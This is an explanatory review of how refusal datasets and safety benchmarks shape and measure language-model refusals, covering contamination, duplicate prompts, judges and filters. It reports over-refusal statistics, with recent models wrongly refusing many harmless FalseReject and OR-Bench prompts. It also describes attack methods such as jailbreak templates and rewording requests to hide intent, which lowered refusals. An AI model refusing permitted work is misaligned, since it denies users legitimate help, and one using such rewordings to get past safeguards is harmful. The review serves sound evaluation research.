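Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30 percent of the time; the rest were ties.

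GPT-5, the first production model to use the method, also did better than o3, though the two models differ in many other ways. Among the unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

The wording of OpenAI's refusals changed over the same period. In the data from Li and colleagues, bare refusals fell from 92 percent of all refusals in GPT-4o to 23 percent in GPT-5 and 9 percent in GPT-5.3. The share of refusals that included some alternative help rose from 7 percent in GPT-4o to 66 percent in GPT-5.

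Safe completions move models away from the stock refusals in older public datasets. The supervised examples come from OpenAI's own policies and models rather than from refusals written elsewhere. But the method doesn't necessarily make different laboratories' refusals less alike. Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a similar preference for answers that follow policy and are also more helpful. Two companies that reward the same qualities can end up with similar refusals without sharing any data.

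The 2023 reply about breaking into a house already had this form, with a refusal, a reason and an offer of legal help. A model that refuses this way today could have learned it from a public dataset, from another model or from a reward for being useful.

### An experiment that would decide it

The evidence contradicts the version of the homogenization claim in which leading models share a stock refusal inherited from public datasets. Their refusal templates differed in 2024, and most of these models have since stopped using templates. It remains plausible that shared datasets make models refuse more of the same requests, particularly open models trained on Tülu 3's mixture, but no study has shown this.

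To find out, researchers could take base models from four laboratories and fine-tune each on four kinds of safety data.

| Version | Requests in the safety data | Writer of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Same for all four base models | Same for all four |
| B | Same for all four | Different for each |
| C | Different for each | Same for all four |
| D | Different for each | Different for each |

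All the request sets would need the same mix of harm categories and the same share of contrast prompts. Every run would use the same general training data, which would contain no refusals. Three random seeds per combination would make 48 training runs, which is feasible for models of about 8 billion parameters.

The researchers would then give every model new prompts unrelated to any of the datasets, including many borderline ones. They should ask each prompt about ten times, because a single model's refusals vary with the random seed and sampling temperature, as *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found. For model $m$ and prompt $i$, let $p_{mi}$ be the share of attempts that the model refuses, and let $q_i$ be the average refusal rate on that prompt among separate reference models that share none of the safety data. The quantity to compare is

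$$e_{mi} = (p_{mi} - \bar{p}_m) - (q_i - \bar{q})$$

where the bars mark averages over all prompts. It removes both the model's general tendency to refuse and the prompt's general tendency to be refused. What remains is whether the model refuses this prompt unusually often or rarely.

The test is how strongly these values correlate between base models from different laboratories. A higher correlation in versions A and B than in C and D would show that shared requests make models refuse the same things. A higher correlation in A and C than in B and D would suggest that the writer of the replies is responsible. Labeling the refusals by reason and wording would show whether the writer's style had spread as well. The correlation between two seeds of the same base model trained on the same data gives a realistic ceiling. If the correlations in all four versions were about equal and well below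 that ceiling, shared refusal datasets would be a poor explanation for the overlap, at least in models of this size after supervised fine-tuning.

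## What happens to a safety test when its prompts become training data?

When a model trains on prompts from a safety test, or on close variants of them, its score predicts less reliably how it will handle harmful requests it has never seen. Public records show that many safety datasets and safety tests are closely related. How much this raises scores is mostly unknown, because the main 2026 measurements of test leakage cover knowledge, mathematics and code, not refusal.

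### Copied prompts, rewritten prompts and shared origins

The simplest case is exact leakage, where a test prompt appears in the training data word for word or nearly so. Lambert and colleagues found a lot of it while building Tülu 3. Before cleaning, WildGuardMix overlapped with 39.7 percent of their Do-Anything-Now test, which wraps harmful requests in jailbreak templates, and with 19 percent of JailbreakTrigger, another jailbreak test. WildJailbreak overlapped with 8.2 percent of WildGuardTest and 6.3 percent of HarmBench. LMSys Chat 1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations that they decided not to use, overlapped with 90.3 percent of Do-Anything-Now.

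Fixing WildGuardMix meant deleting 1.1 percent of its records. Even that small a share can matter, because the Do-Anything-Now test has only 300 prompts and a few hundred training records can cover a large part of it.

An overlap between a test's prompts and training data doesn't prove that anyone copied the test. Do-Anything-Now takes its templates from jailbreaks that people had already shared online, and chatbot users pasted the same templates into their conversations. A template can also make up most of a prompt, so the training data may contain the template but not the harmful request inside it.

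Derivation is harder to find, because someone writes new training prompts from a test's prompts and changes the wording enough that a search for matching text finds nothing. In shared origin, the training and test prompts come from the same process, and no one uses the test to write training data. Developers produce one large batch of prompts and divide it into a training split and a test split, as with WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. A high score on such a test split shows that the model handles what this process produces, including its most common topics and disguises, which may not be what real users write.

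### What a model learns from a leaked refusal test

When a knowledge test leaks into training data, models can memorize its answers, but those answers don't help them solve other problems. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which accuracy fell by up to 13 percent when models were tested on a private imitation of GSM8K instead of the public version.

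The right response to nearly every harmful prompt in a refusal test is a refusal, so a model can score well by learning to refuse those particular prompts. It can learn this from leaked prompts only if they came with refusals. Training on a web page that lists HarmBench's prompts without replies wouldn't directly teach a model to refuse them, and training on a chat log in which a chatbot complied could lower the model's score.

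Suppose 15 percent of a test's prompts leaked with refusals attached. The model refuses 98 percent of those and 70 percent of the rest. The reported refusal rate is

$$0.15 \times 98 + 0.85 \times 70 = 74.2$$

percent, while the rate on prompts the model hasn't seen is 70. In general the inflation is the leaked share times the difference between the two rates, here $0.15 \times 28 = 4.2$ points. With a leaked share of 39.7 percent, the overlap between WildGuardMix and Do-Anything-Now before cleaning, the same rates would add 11 points.

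The example treats the 70 percent as fixed, but in practice it would change. A model trained to refuse some requests also refuses similar ones, which is how the reasoning model became far safer after ten training examples. Training on leaked prompts would therefore also raise the refusal rate on the other 85 percent, and that part of the gain is real. A developer can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain is real.

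Leaked prompts skew tests of false refusal in the opposite direction. If XSTest's safe prompts enter the training data with helpful answers, the model will wrongly refuse fewer of them without becoming better at judging harmless requests in general.

### FalseReject and the benchmarks behind it

Zhang and colleagues derived FalseReject from harmful prompts in eight existing datasets, most of them benchmarks: ALERT, CoCoNot, HarmBench, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, OR-Bench, SORRY-Bench and XSTest. FalseReject's list of 44 topics also follows SORRY-Bench's.

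The construction had four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 405B listed the people, places, objects and concepts in each harmful prompt. It did this several times, and a vote picked the best list.
2. A language model acting as the generator received the list along with the original prompt, and had to turn them into a harmless prompt that looked unsafe.
3. A second model judged whether the result was really unsafe, and the generator used its comments to make the next attempt look worse.
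4. A prompt survived if at least one of four models refused it and a final check found it harmless.

The researchers then removed near-duplicates, but this step compared FalseReject's prompts only with one another, not with the benchmarks. An ordinary text search would probably find little overlap anyway, because the generator's task was to write new prompts.

Two of FalseReject's source benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench, were also used to test the finished models. This makes OR-Bench a weaker outside check on FalseReject, though still a better one than FalseReject's own test. The overlap may be limited to topics, because FalseReject took its entities from harmful prompts and the OR-Bench prompts in the test are harmless.

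Training on FalseReject, which drew on SORRY-Bench, showed no sign of giving a model a special advantage on that test. When Zhang and colleagues added FalseReject to OpenThoughts reasoning data, Llama-3 8B gained 65 points on SORRY-Bench. It also gained 62 on StrongREJECT and 83 on AdvBench, which FalseReject didn't draw on. If this overlap had inflated the SORRY-Bench score, that gain should have been larger than the other two. The comparison is crude because all three scores ended near 100.

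### WildGuard as training data, test and judge

Tülu 3's training data includes WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Two of the model's six safety tests are the test splits of those datasets. All six tests use the WildGuard classifier, which was itself trained on WildGuardMix, to determine whether the model refused.

Lambert and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two datasets are popular for training, but explain that the tests check whether the replies a model writes would satisfy a filter such as WildGuard. Remembering labels therefore doesn't raise a model's score.

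This resolves one concern but leaves two others. The test prompts still come from the same process as the training prompts, so they can't show how the model handles requests that process doesn't generate. And if WildGuardMix omits a type of harm, the model won't have trained on it, the test split won't contain it, and the judge won't have learned to recognize it. An independently built test set or judge might have exposed the gap, but here both share a source with the training data.

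A rough check is to compare Tülu 3 with Meta's own assistant versions of the same Llama 3.1 base models. The 70B Tülu 3 scored an average of 22 points higher than Meta's model on the two tests with sibling training data, and 6 points higher on the other four. For the 8B models, the leads were 13 and 9 points. Shared origin would produce a larger lead on the sibling tests. But much of the difference between the leads comes from Do-Anything-Now, where the 70B Tülu 3 scored 12 points lower than Meta's model, and XSTest left little room for improvement.

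The developers also set aside "unseen" tests, which they looked at only after finishing the models, to check whether they had tuned their recipe to particular benchmarks. These tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following, but not safety.

Their screening for copies was careful, but it can miss short safety prompts. It flags a test prompt when runs of eight tokens shared with a training prompt cover more than half of it. "How to kill a Python process?" has six words, too few to contain a run of eight, so this rule can't flag it even if the training data holds an exact copy. Many of XSTest's prompts are about this length, so XSTest's absence from the list of overlapping tests is weak evidence that it didn't leak.

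They also tried comparing prompts by meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), which could in principle catch paraphrases. They gave this up because they couldn't tell a paraphrase of a test prompt from a prompt that was merely on the same subject. For safety data, that distinction is needed to tell whether a prompt was derived from the test or just covers the same topic.

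### Olmo 3 on tests from outside its development

Olmo 3's developers kept Tülu 3's six safety tests for development and added four held-out tests: StrongREJECT, ToxiGen, WMDP and BBQ. Only StrongREJECT, which combines forbidden requests with 37 jailbreak techniques, closely matches the older tests. Nearly every model in the comparison scores 100 on ToxiGen, WMDP measures a model's knowledge of dangerous facts, and BBQ measures social bias.

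Raw scores on different tests aren't comparable, so the table compares Olmo 3 Instruct with assistants from other developers. The last two columns, calculated from the scores in *Olmo 3*, show how far Olmo 3 Instruct gets from the other models' average toward a perfect score, as a share of that distance.

| Test | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Average of five other models | Distance covered, 7B | Distance covered, 32B |
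|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 99.6 | 89.8 | 96% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 94.9 | 80.9 | 73% | 78% |
| WildJailbreak test, harmful prompts | 69.1 | 36.3 | 52% | 41% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 75.2 | 54.8 | 45% | 64% |
| JailbreakTrigger | 79.2 | 67.1 | 37% | 28% |
| XSTest | 93.2 | 91.7 | 18% | 16% |
| StrongREJECT (held back) | 88.1 | 81.2 | 37% | 40% |

*The 32B column compares Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B with six other models.*

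The 7B model leads by 33 points on the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, whose training split it trained on. It leads by only 7 points on StrongREJECT, where the other models already did well and left less room for improvement. As a share of the possible improvement, the StrongREJECT gain falls within the range of the development tests, toward the low end for the 7B model and in the middle for the 32B one. Olmo 3's safety training evidently carries over to a test that didn't guide its development. These numbers are also consistent with some inflation on WildGuardTest, but StrongREJECT uses a different judge and a graded score, so small differences mean little.

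Holding a test back keeps developers from tuning toward it, but doesn't keep its prompts out of training data. StrongREJECT's prompts have been public since 2024, so they could still be in Olmo 3's web data.

To screen that data, the Olmo team wrote a tool called decon. It samples short word sequences (n-grams) from a training document and looks them up in an index of test questions. When it finds one, it searches outward in both directions for more from the same question. It then computes how much of the question the document contains:

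$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{shared}} \text{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in \text{question}} \text{idf}(y)}$$

The weight $\text{idf}$ is higher for rarer sequences, so a shared phrase like "how do I make a" adds little to the score. If the test also supplies an answer or a background passage, matches there add to the score. Decon lowers the scores of short texts unless the match is perfect, because short matches are more often accidental.

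Decon's design suits exam questions better than refusal prompts, which are often short and have no answer that could confirm a doubtful match. Decon would find an exact copy of a harmful request more reliably than one with two words changed.

It's unclear whether decon screened for safety tests. The team describes it as a tool for base-model data, and the evaluation suites for Olmo 3's base models contain no safety test. Much of Olmo 3's safety data came from Tülu 3, whose developers had screened it against the six older tests but not against StrongREJECT. The mid-training pool may also overlap with a test, because it includes examples that Tülu 3's developers had filtered out, possibly for that reason.

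### What the contamination studies of 2026 checked

The clearest recent evidence of leakage comes from base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test. The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, and none of it was in the input.

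ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 percent of the HumanEval coding problems and 85 percent of the science questions in OpenBookQA. It even copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions. The study then marked every leaked question as wrong, which lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models.

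None of the 20 benchmarks is a safety test. The method would need changes to work on one, since a HarmBench prompt has no reference answer to match. Researchers could instead count the prompts a base model recites, but reciting a harmful request doesn't show that the model would refuse it.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by which remedies fail against it. They distinguish five types:

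- direct, where the test item itself is in the training data, including as a paraphrase or translation;
- derivative, where the training data contains the documents from which someone wrote the item;
- temporal, where the model trained after the answer to a forecasting question became known;
- distributional, where the item is new but follows a pattern that is common in training;
- acquired, where the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

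When a test and a training set share an origin, the contamination is distributional. A test built from Anthropic's red-team questions would have derivative contamination, since so many training sets contain those questions. FalseReject is a borderline case. Keeping the benchmarks secret would have prevented the contamination, which points to the direct type under the taxonomy's rule, but the prompts that entered the training data were harmless ones related to the benchmark items, not the items themselves. The temporal and acquired types hardly apply to refusal, because there is no hidden answer to find.

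Angulo and colleagues also had two coders read 41 documents, about half released by AI organizations and the rest research papers, to see what each disclosed about its tests. No document addressed all five types. The audit recorded only disclosures and didn't test any benchmark for leaked items. The coders often disagreed about which types applied to a document, so developers might struggle to fill in such a report consistently.

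### Remedies and their limits

Keeping test prompts private prevents direct leakage, but according to Angulo and colleagues, it prevents none of the other four types. A model trained on WildGuardMix would have the same advantage on WildGuardTest even if the Allen Institute had never published the test. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that private tests make it harder for outsiders to verify results. Private tests also don't stay private for long when the model is closed, because the evaluator has to send every prompt to the company that runs it.

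Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not train on. The test's makers would release the activations (internal values) that a reference model computes from a prompt, instead of the prompt's text, and other developers would translate these into activations for their own models. The idea is attractive for harmful requests because nobody would have to publish them in readable form. But a model that can answer a request can usually repeat it too, which would reveal the text. Translation errors could also matter more for refusal than for arithmetic if small shifts in a model's activations can change whether it refuses.

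Fresh prompts help address copying and memorization. They are informative on coding tasks, where *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 percent of 89 familiar tasks but 62.5 percent after small changes to them. A similar drop in refusals would be ambiguous, because Klerings and colleagues showed that models refuse harmful requests less often when the requests take certain grammatical forms, whether or not anyone leaked the originals. New prompts also take effort to write, and replacing a test every year makes it hard to compare models from different years.

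Screening is the most common remedy, and developers apply it unevenly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, checks its fine-tuning data against all the benchmarks it reports by searching for shared eight-word phrases. Only the mathematics and knowledge tests, which it considers most prone to leakage, also get a more exhaustive phrase search, a search by meaning and a manual check. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses a language model to write harmless requests from WildGuardMix's training prompts, then drops any that are too similar to a HarmBench or OR-Bench prompt. A request is too similar if at least half of the distinct four-character sequences found in either text appear in both. Unlike an eight-word search, this check works on short prompts, but it would still miss a paraphrase that shares few words with the original.

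Screening by lineage means checking which tests a dataset derives from, regardless of wording. For a model trained on FalseReject, it would rule out all eight source datasets as clean tests, which no text search would do. It works only where developers document their sources. It would also leave few usable tests if applied strictly, because the tests draw on one another. Do-Anything-Now uses HarmBench's requests, and some of HarmBench's own requests are modeled on AdvBench's.

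Developers can also keep a contaminated test and adjust the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts leaked prompts as failures, which would lower the 74.2 percent in the earlier example to 59.5 percent, a lower bound well below the true 70 percent. Excluding the leaked prompts gives 70 percent, provided they were no easier or harder than the others. Both adjustments require a list of leaked prompts, and neither corrects for shared origin, where no test prompt appears in the training data but the test as a whole resembles it too closely.

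Shared origin calls for a comparison between models. Let $T$ be a model's refusal rate on the suspect test and $F$ its rate on fresh harmful prompts from an unrelated source. The inflation is roughly

$$(T - F)_{\text{trained on related data}} - (T - F)_{\text{not trained on it}}$$

The second difference corrects for one set of prompts being harder than the other. Half of this comparison already exists for Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues trained an 8B version without the safety datasets, and it averaged 74.7 on the six safety tests, compared with 93.1 for the version trained with them. Testing both models on a few hundred newly written harmful requests would show how much of that 18-point gain remains on prompts unconnected to the training data.

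## Do refusal benchmarks measure safety even when nothing has leaked?

Refusal benchmarks measure safety only partly. Each one shows whether a model declines a particular set of requests, most of them bluntly worded. A model that fails such a test has a real problem, but a high score is harder to interpret. AdvBench repeats many of its requests, and recent models pass several other tests almost perfectly. Even the gap between two models can depend on how researchers count refusals.

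### Repeated requests in AdvBench

AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts but far fewer distinct requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the embeddings of every pair of prompts. They called a prompt unique if its similarity to every other prompt was below a chosen threshold, with 1 as a perfect match. At a threshold of 0.85, about 11 percent of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of GSM8K's math problems. HarmBench's 200 ordinary text requests had much less duplication. At the same threshold, 16 percent had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5 percent in a matching GSM8K sample.

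These figures depend heavily on the similarity threshold. The share of AdvBench prompts with a near-duplicate falls from about 89 percent at 0.85 to 45 percent at 0.95 and 11 percent at 0.99. The comparison with GSM8K also favors mathematics, because each GSM8K problem describes a different situation, while AdvBench's prompts are short commands that often start with the same words. Golchin and Wetter used a threshold of 0.9 for their own tests of models and kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts and all 200 of HarmBench's.

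Duplicates matter because each copy counts toward the score. If request $g$ appears in $n_g$ versions and the model refuses a share $r_g$ of them, the reported refusal rate is

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g r_g}{\sum_g n_g}$$

Suppose that 50 of AdvBench's 207 distinct requests account for 363 of the prompts, and that the other 157 appear once each. Two invented models would then score as follows.

| Model | Refuses, repeated requests | Refuses, single requests | Score on 520 prompts | Score on 207 requests |
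|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| B | 70% | 100% | 79% | 93% |

Model A looks safer on the full set, and Model B looks safer once the duplicates are removed. Golchin and Wetter warn that duplicates inflate safety scores, as they do for A, but duplicates can also lower a score. For most recent models the effect is probably small. The ten models in the study complied with only 3.9 percent of the 207 remaining prompts on average, so duplicates could not raise the average safety score by much.

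Duplicate questions also make a score look more precise than it is. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports that 162 of the 200 questions in its own set are distinct. It estimates that error bars based on all 200 are too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162} = 1.11$. The same formula gives a factor of 1.58 for AdvBench.

Even this correction is too small when a few groups are large. If a model treated all versions of a question alike, the effective number of questions would be

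$$\frac{\left(\sum_g n_g\right)^2}{\sum_g n_g^2}$$

This comes to about 82 for the *FUSE* set, whose largest groups have 12, 9 and 7 members. Dropping the copies would therefore make the result more precise, even though the test would have fewer questions.

### Prompts in common

Benchmarks also share prompts, so results on two of them can agree partly because their prompts overlap. Golchin and Wetter found that 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts came directly from AdvBench. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes 70 percent of the prompts as new and the rest as mostly taken from earlier collections. *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports that 18 of its 100 harmful requests came from AdvBench, 27 came from HarmBench or a related competition, and 55 were new. Good results on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence.

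Exact overlap between benchmarks is small. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* combined 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks, including AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and removed only 27 as repeats. Its check evidently caught little beyond exact copies, since Golchin and Wetter's threshold would have removed 313 prompts from AdvBench alone.

A search for copies also misses rewritten prompts. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) merged the topic lists of ten earlier datasets, reused some of their prompts, and phrased every request as a command. Only 26 of its 440 prompts exactly match an earlier one, but this count understates how much it drew on those datasets. Xie, Qi and colleagues also found that the earlier datasets had nearly three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm, so an average over them would give fraud more weight even though no one decided that it should.

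Comparing prompts by meaning reveals more of the sources that datasets share, though not all of them. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that 18.6 percent of the prompts in its content moderation dataset closely match a prompt in BeaverTails, and attributes this to both datasets drawing on Anthropic's HH data. WildGuardMix also includes prompts from Anthropic, yet its overlap with the ExpGuard dataset was only 5.1 percent. Evidently, two datasets can draw on the same collection and still have few similar prompts.

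### Blunt wording

The requests in these benchmarks are usually worded so that the harm is obvious. Golchin and Wetter counted the most common phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found many like "steal sensitive information", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that people with bad intentions rarely talk like this to a chatbot. They base this on earlier research on attacks, not a sample of real misuse, so it's unclear how unrealistic the prompts are. A model should still refuse blunt requests, but these are the easiest harmful requests to refuse.

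When Golchin and Wetter removed the overt wording but kept the intent, refusals fell sharply in every model they tested. A high score on the original prompts is therefore poor evidence of how a model handles less explicit harmful requests. The result relies, though, on a language model's judgment that the reworded requests had the same intent.

Models appear to react to more than alarming words. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. One pair consists of a request to plan a fake charity and a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on thousands of public prompts, including these. The models refused 70 to 96 percent of the harmful requests and 3 to 10 percent of the harmless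 ones. A model that refused every mention of an alarming topic would have refused the harmless requests too.

Golchin and Wetter also think that closed laboratories likely rely too much on the kind of wording found in public datasets, both in their safety training and in their internal safety tests. They reason that they worked out the weakness from public data alone, and it turned up in every model regardless of developer. The models had also appeared reasonably safe in both the companies' own tests and the public benchmarks.

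This is plausible, but all of the evidence is about behavior, and none of it traces a dataset into a model's training. A company whose testers wrote their own blunt requests would end up with much the same weakness as one that trained on AdvBench. A company with varied safety data might too, if its model were bad at inferring intent from indirect language. The agreement between internal and public tests is also weak evidence, since two different tests can both be too easy.

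The experiment that linked refusals to the word "Share" in VLGuard tested the model before and after training on the dataset. No comparable test exists for the closed models. The finding is a good reason to doubt their scores on blunt prompts, but it gives almost no evidence of whether their developers used public refusal datasets.

### Tests that recent models nearly always pass

The August 2026 screening covered 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. Each model answered each prompt once, and a reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as a refusal. The judges' joint verdict matched a human reader's 91 percent of the time on a sample weighted toward difficult cases. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused.

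| Test | Prompts | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| OKTest | 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OR-Bench (hard subset) | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 25.9% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
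| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 36.7% | 27.1% | 15.2% |

*Refusals that the models wrote themselves. Requests stopped by a separate filter are not included.*

The six models each refused between one and seven prompts on XSTest, and between zero and two of CoCoNot's harmless prompts. These gaps are too small to support a ranking, especially with one reply per prompt. XSTest exposed a serious problem in Llama 2 in 2023, but it hardly separates these six models. OKTest, an older collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, also hardly separates them.

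Models haven't stopped refusing harmless requests, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 4 of XSTest's safe prompts and more than 500 of FalseReject's. Someone who looked only at XSTest would think the problem was solved. Part of the improvement on XSTest may come from training on contrast prompts modeled on it, but the test is no longer much use for comparing these models even if all of the improvement is real.

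FalseReject still separates the models well, but some of Haiku's refusals on it may be caution that a reasonable reviewer would defend. A test can separate models because it is hard or because its labels are debatable, and refusal rates alone don't distinguish the two.

Scores on tests of harmful requests are also approaching the maximum. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined results for 81 models on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. The average pass rate was between 92 and 94 percent on three of its four refusal tests: Anthropic's red-team data, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest's unsafe prompts. Only HarmBench, where the average was 67 percent, had enough variation for a closer analysis.

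### Phrases, judges and filters

Searching replies for stock phrases overstates some models' refusal rates and understates others'. Over the whole screening, a phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, while the judges put it at 20.9 percent, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0 percent and the judges 11.5 percent, because Opus tends to decline in a more conversational way. The phrase search therefore makes GPT-5 mini appear to refuse almost five times as often as Opus 5, when by the judges' count it refuses less than twice as often.

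*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found a similar weakness in a smaller check against human labels, using 200 replies from 32 models. A search for 31 phrases from HarmBench's list found 53 of the 94 refusals. Most of the 41 it missed were indirect. Of the replies it flagged, 93 percent were refusals. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, agreed with the human labels on 94 percent of the 200 replies.

Counting refusals by phrase search can mislead a study of how refusal data affects a model, because the data also changes how refusals begin. A model trained to decline without apologizing would appear less cautious under such a search, even if it declined exactly the same requests.

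Trained classifiers have weaknesses too. In 2024, Xie, Qi and colleagues compared several automated judges with thousands of human labels, counting a reply as compliance if it gave substantial help, even if it also apologized. Agreement beyond chance was 0.37 for a phrase search, 0.61 for WildGuard and 0.81 for a small model trained on the team's own labels. WildGuard did much better on XSTest replies, as described earlier. Its lower score here may come from the different definition or from harder replies, since half were responses to requests that had been reworded, translated or encoded. Either way, results from different judges aren't interchangeable.

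Some refusals come from a separate filter that a company runs to stop requests before or during the model's reply. In the screening, Anthropic's filter blocked 794 requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Of the blocked requests, 517 were prompts that the test makers had labeled harmless.

How a researcher treats these blocks can change the result substantially. On HarmBench, Opus 5 itself refused 59.7 percent of the prompts, the lowest rate of the six models. The filter stopped another 34.6 percent, so a user would have been refused on 94.3 percent. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Opus 5 itself refused only 6.2 percent of the harmless prompts, but the filter blocked another 17.4 percent. The filters for the other five models acted much less often, and neither Haiku 4.5 nor GPT-5 mini had any requests blocked before the model replied. Counting every blocked request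 as a refusal would therefore compare Opus 5 and its filter with Haiku 4.5 alone.

Only the written refusals are evidence of what the model learned from refusal datasets. Anthropic could also have trained the filter on public data, since WildGuardMix exists for that purpose, but the screening doesn't show whether it did.

### Changes from one run to the next

Safety scores also vary for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on ordinary instructions with no safety content. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained on the same data for the same length of time complied with 73 and 82 percent of SORRY-Bench's requests.

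Repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores when its replies were sampled randomly, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning. Making the sampling more random raised Llama's average compliance but had no clear effect on Mistral's. These are small models whose safety training was already wearing off, so a finished commercial model's scores may well vary less.

The screening offers some evidence that it is. Each harmless prompt that a model had refused was sent to that model four more times. Depending on the model, 2 to 15 percent of these prompts then got a mix of refusals and answers. But the percentage depends on how one counts replies that the judges disagreed about, and for GPT-5.6 sol it could be anywhere from 1 to 29 percent.

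The test setup can affect scores more than the seed does. When Xie, Qi and colleagues left out the special markers that normally surround a user's message, compliance rose by 7 to 30 percentage points in Llama 2 and Gemma models but hardly changed in Llama 3 models. Two laboratories could report quite different scores for the same model because one formatted the prompts incorrectly.

### What a score can support

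Even an accurate HarmBench score combines several different things. Stewart and colleagues tested whether one underlying tendency to refuse could explain which models pass which requests. In the basic version of such a model, the probability that model $i$ passes request $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's tendency to refuse, $b_j$ is how hard the request is to pass, and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They fitted versions with one tendency and with several, then had each predict results it hadn't seen. Giving every model three separate tendencies, for plain requests, requests with a supporting context and requests for copyrighted text, reduced the prediction error from 0.322 to 0.258.

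Copyright requests stood out most, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model has memorized it. Without them, a small difference between plain and contextual requests remained, with errors of 0.293 for one tendency and 0.278 for two. The analysis also relies on HELM's judges rather than HarmBench's own classifier. Still, the results are a good reason to report plain, contextual, and copyright requests separately.

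Refusal benchmarks don't reliably rank models the same way either. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on two refusal tests were often only weakly related. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests they compared, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. They point out that weak agreement doesn't prove a test is bad, since refusal may cover several behaviors. They also found that models with better scores on harmful requests tended to do worse on harmless ones, so a high refusal score can partly reflect general caution.

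A score can still support narrower claims. If a model helps with many of AdvBench's blunt requests, its safety training is weak, and the duplicates and unrealistic wording do little to explain the result. But a model can refuse all of these requests and still fail to recognize less obvious harm.

Scores are also useful for comparing two versions of a model that differ only in training data, if the prompts, judge and settings stay the same. For example, the drop in HarmBench compliance after adding WildJailbreak to Tulu 2's data is far too large to be explained by a random seed or a few repeated prompts. A two-point difference on XSTest between models from different companies does not rule out those causes.
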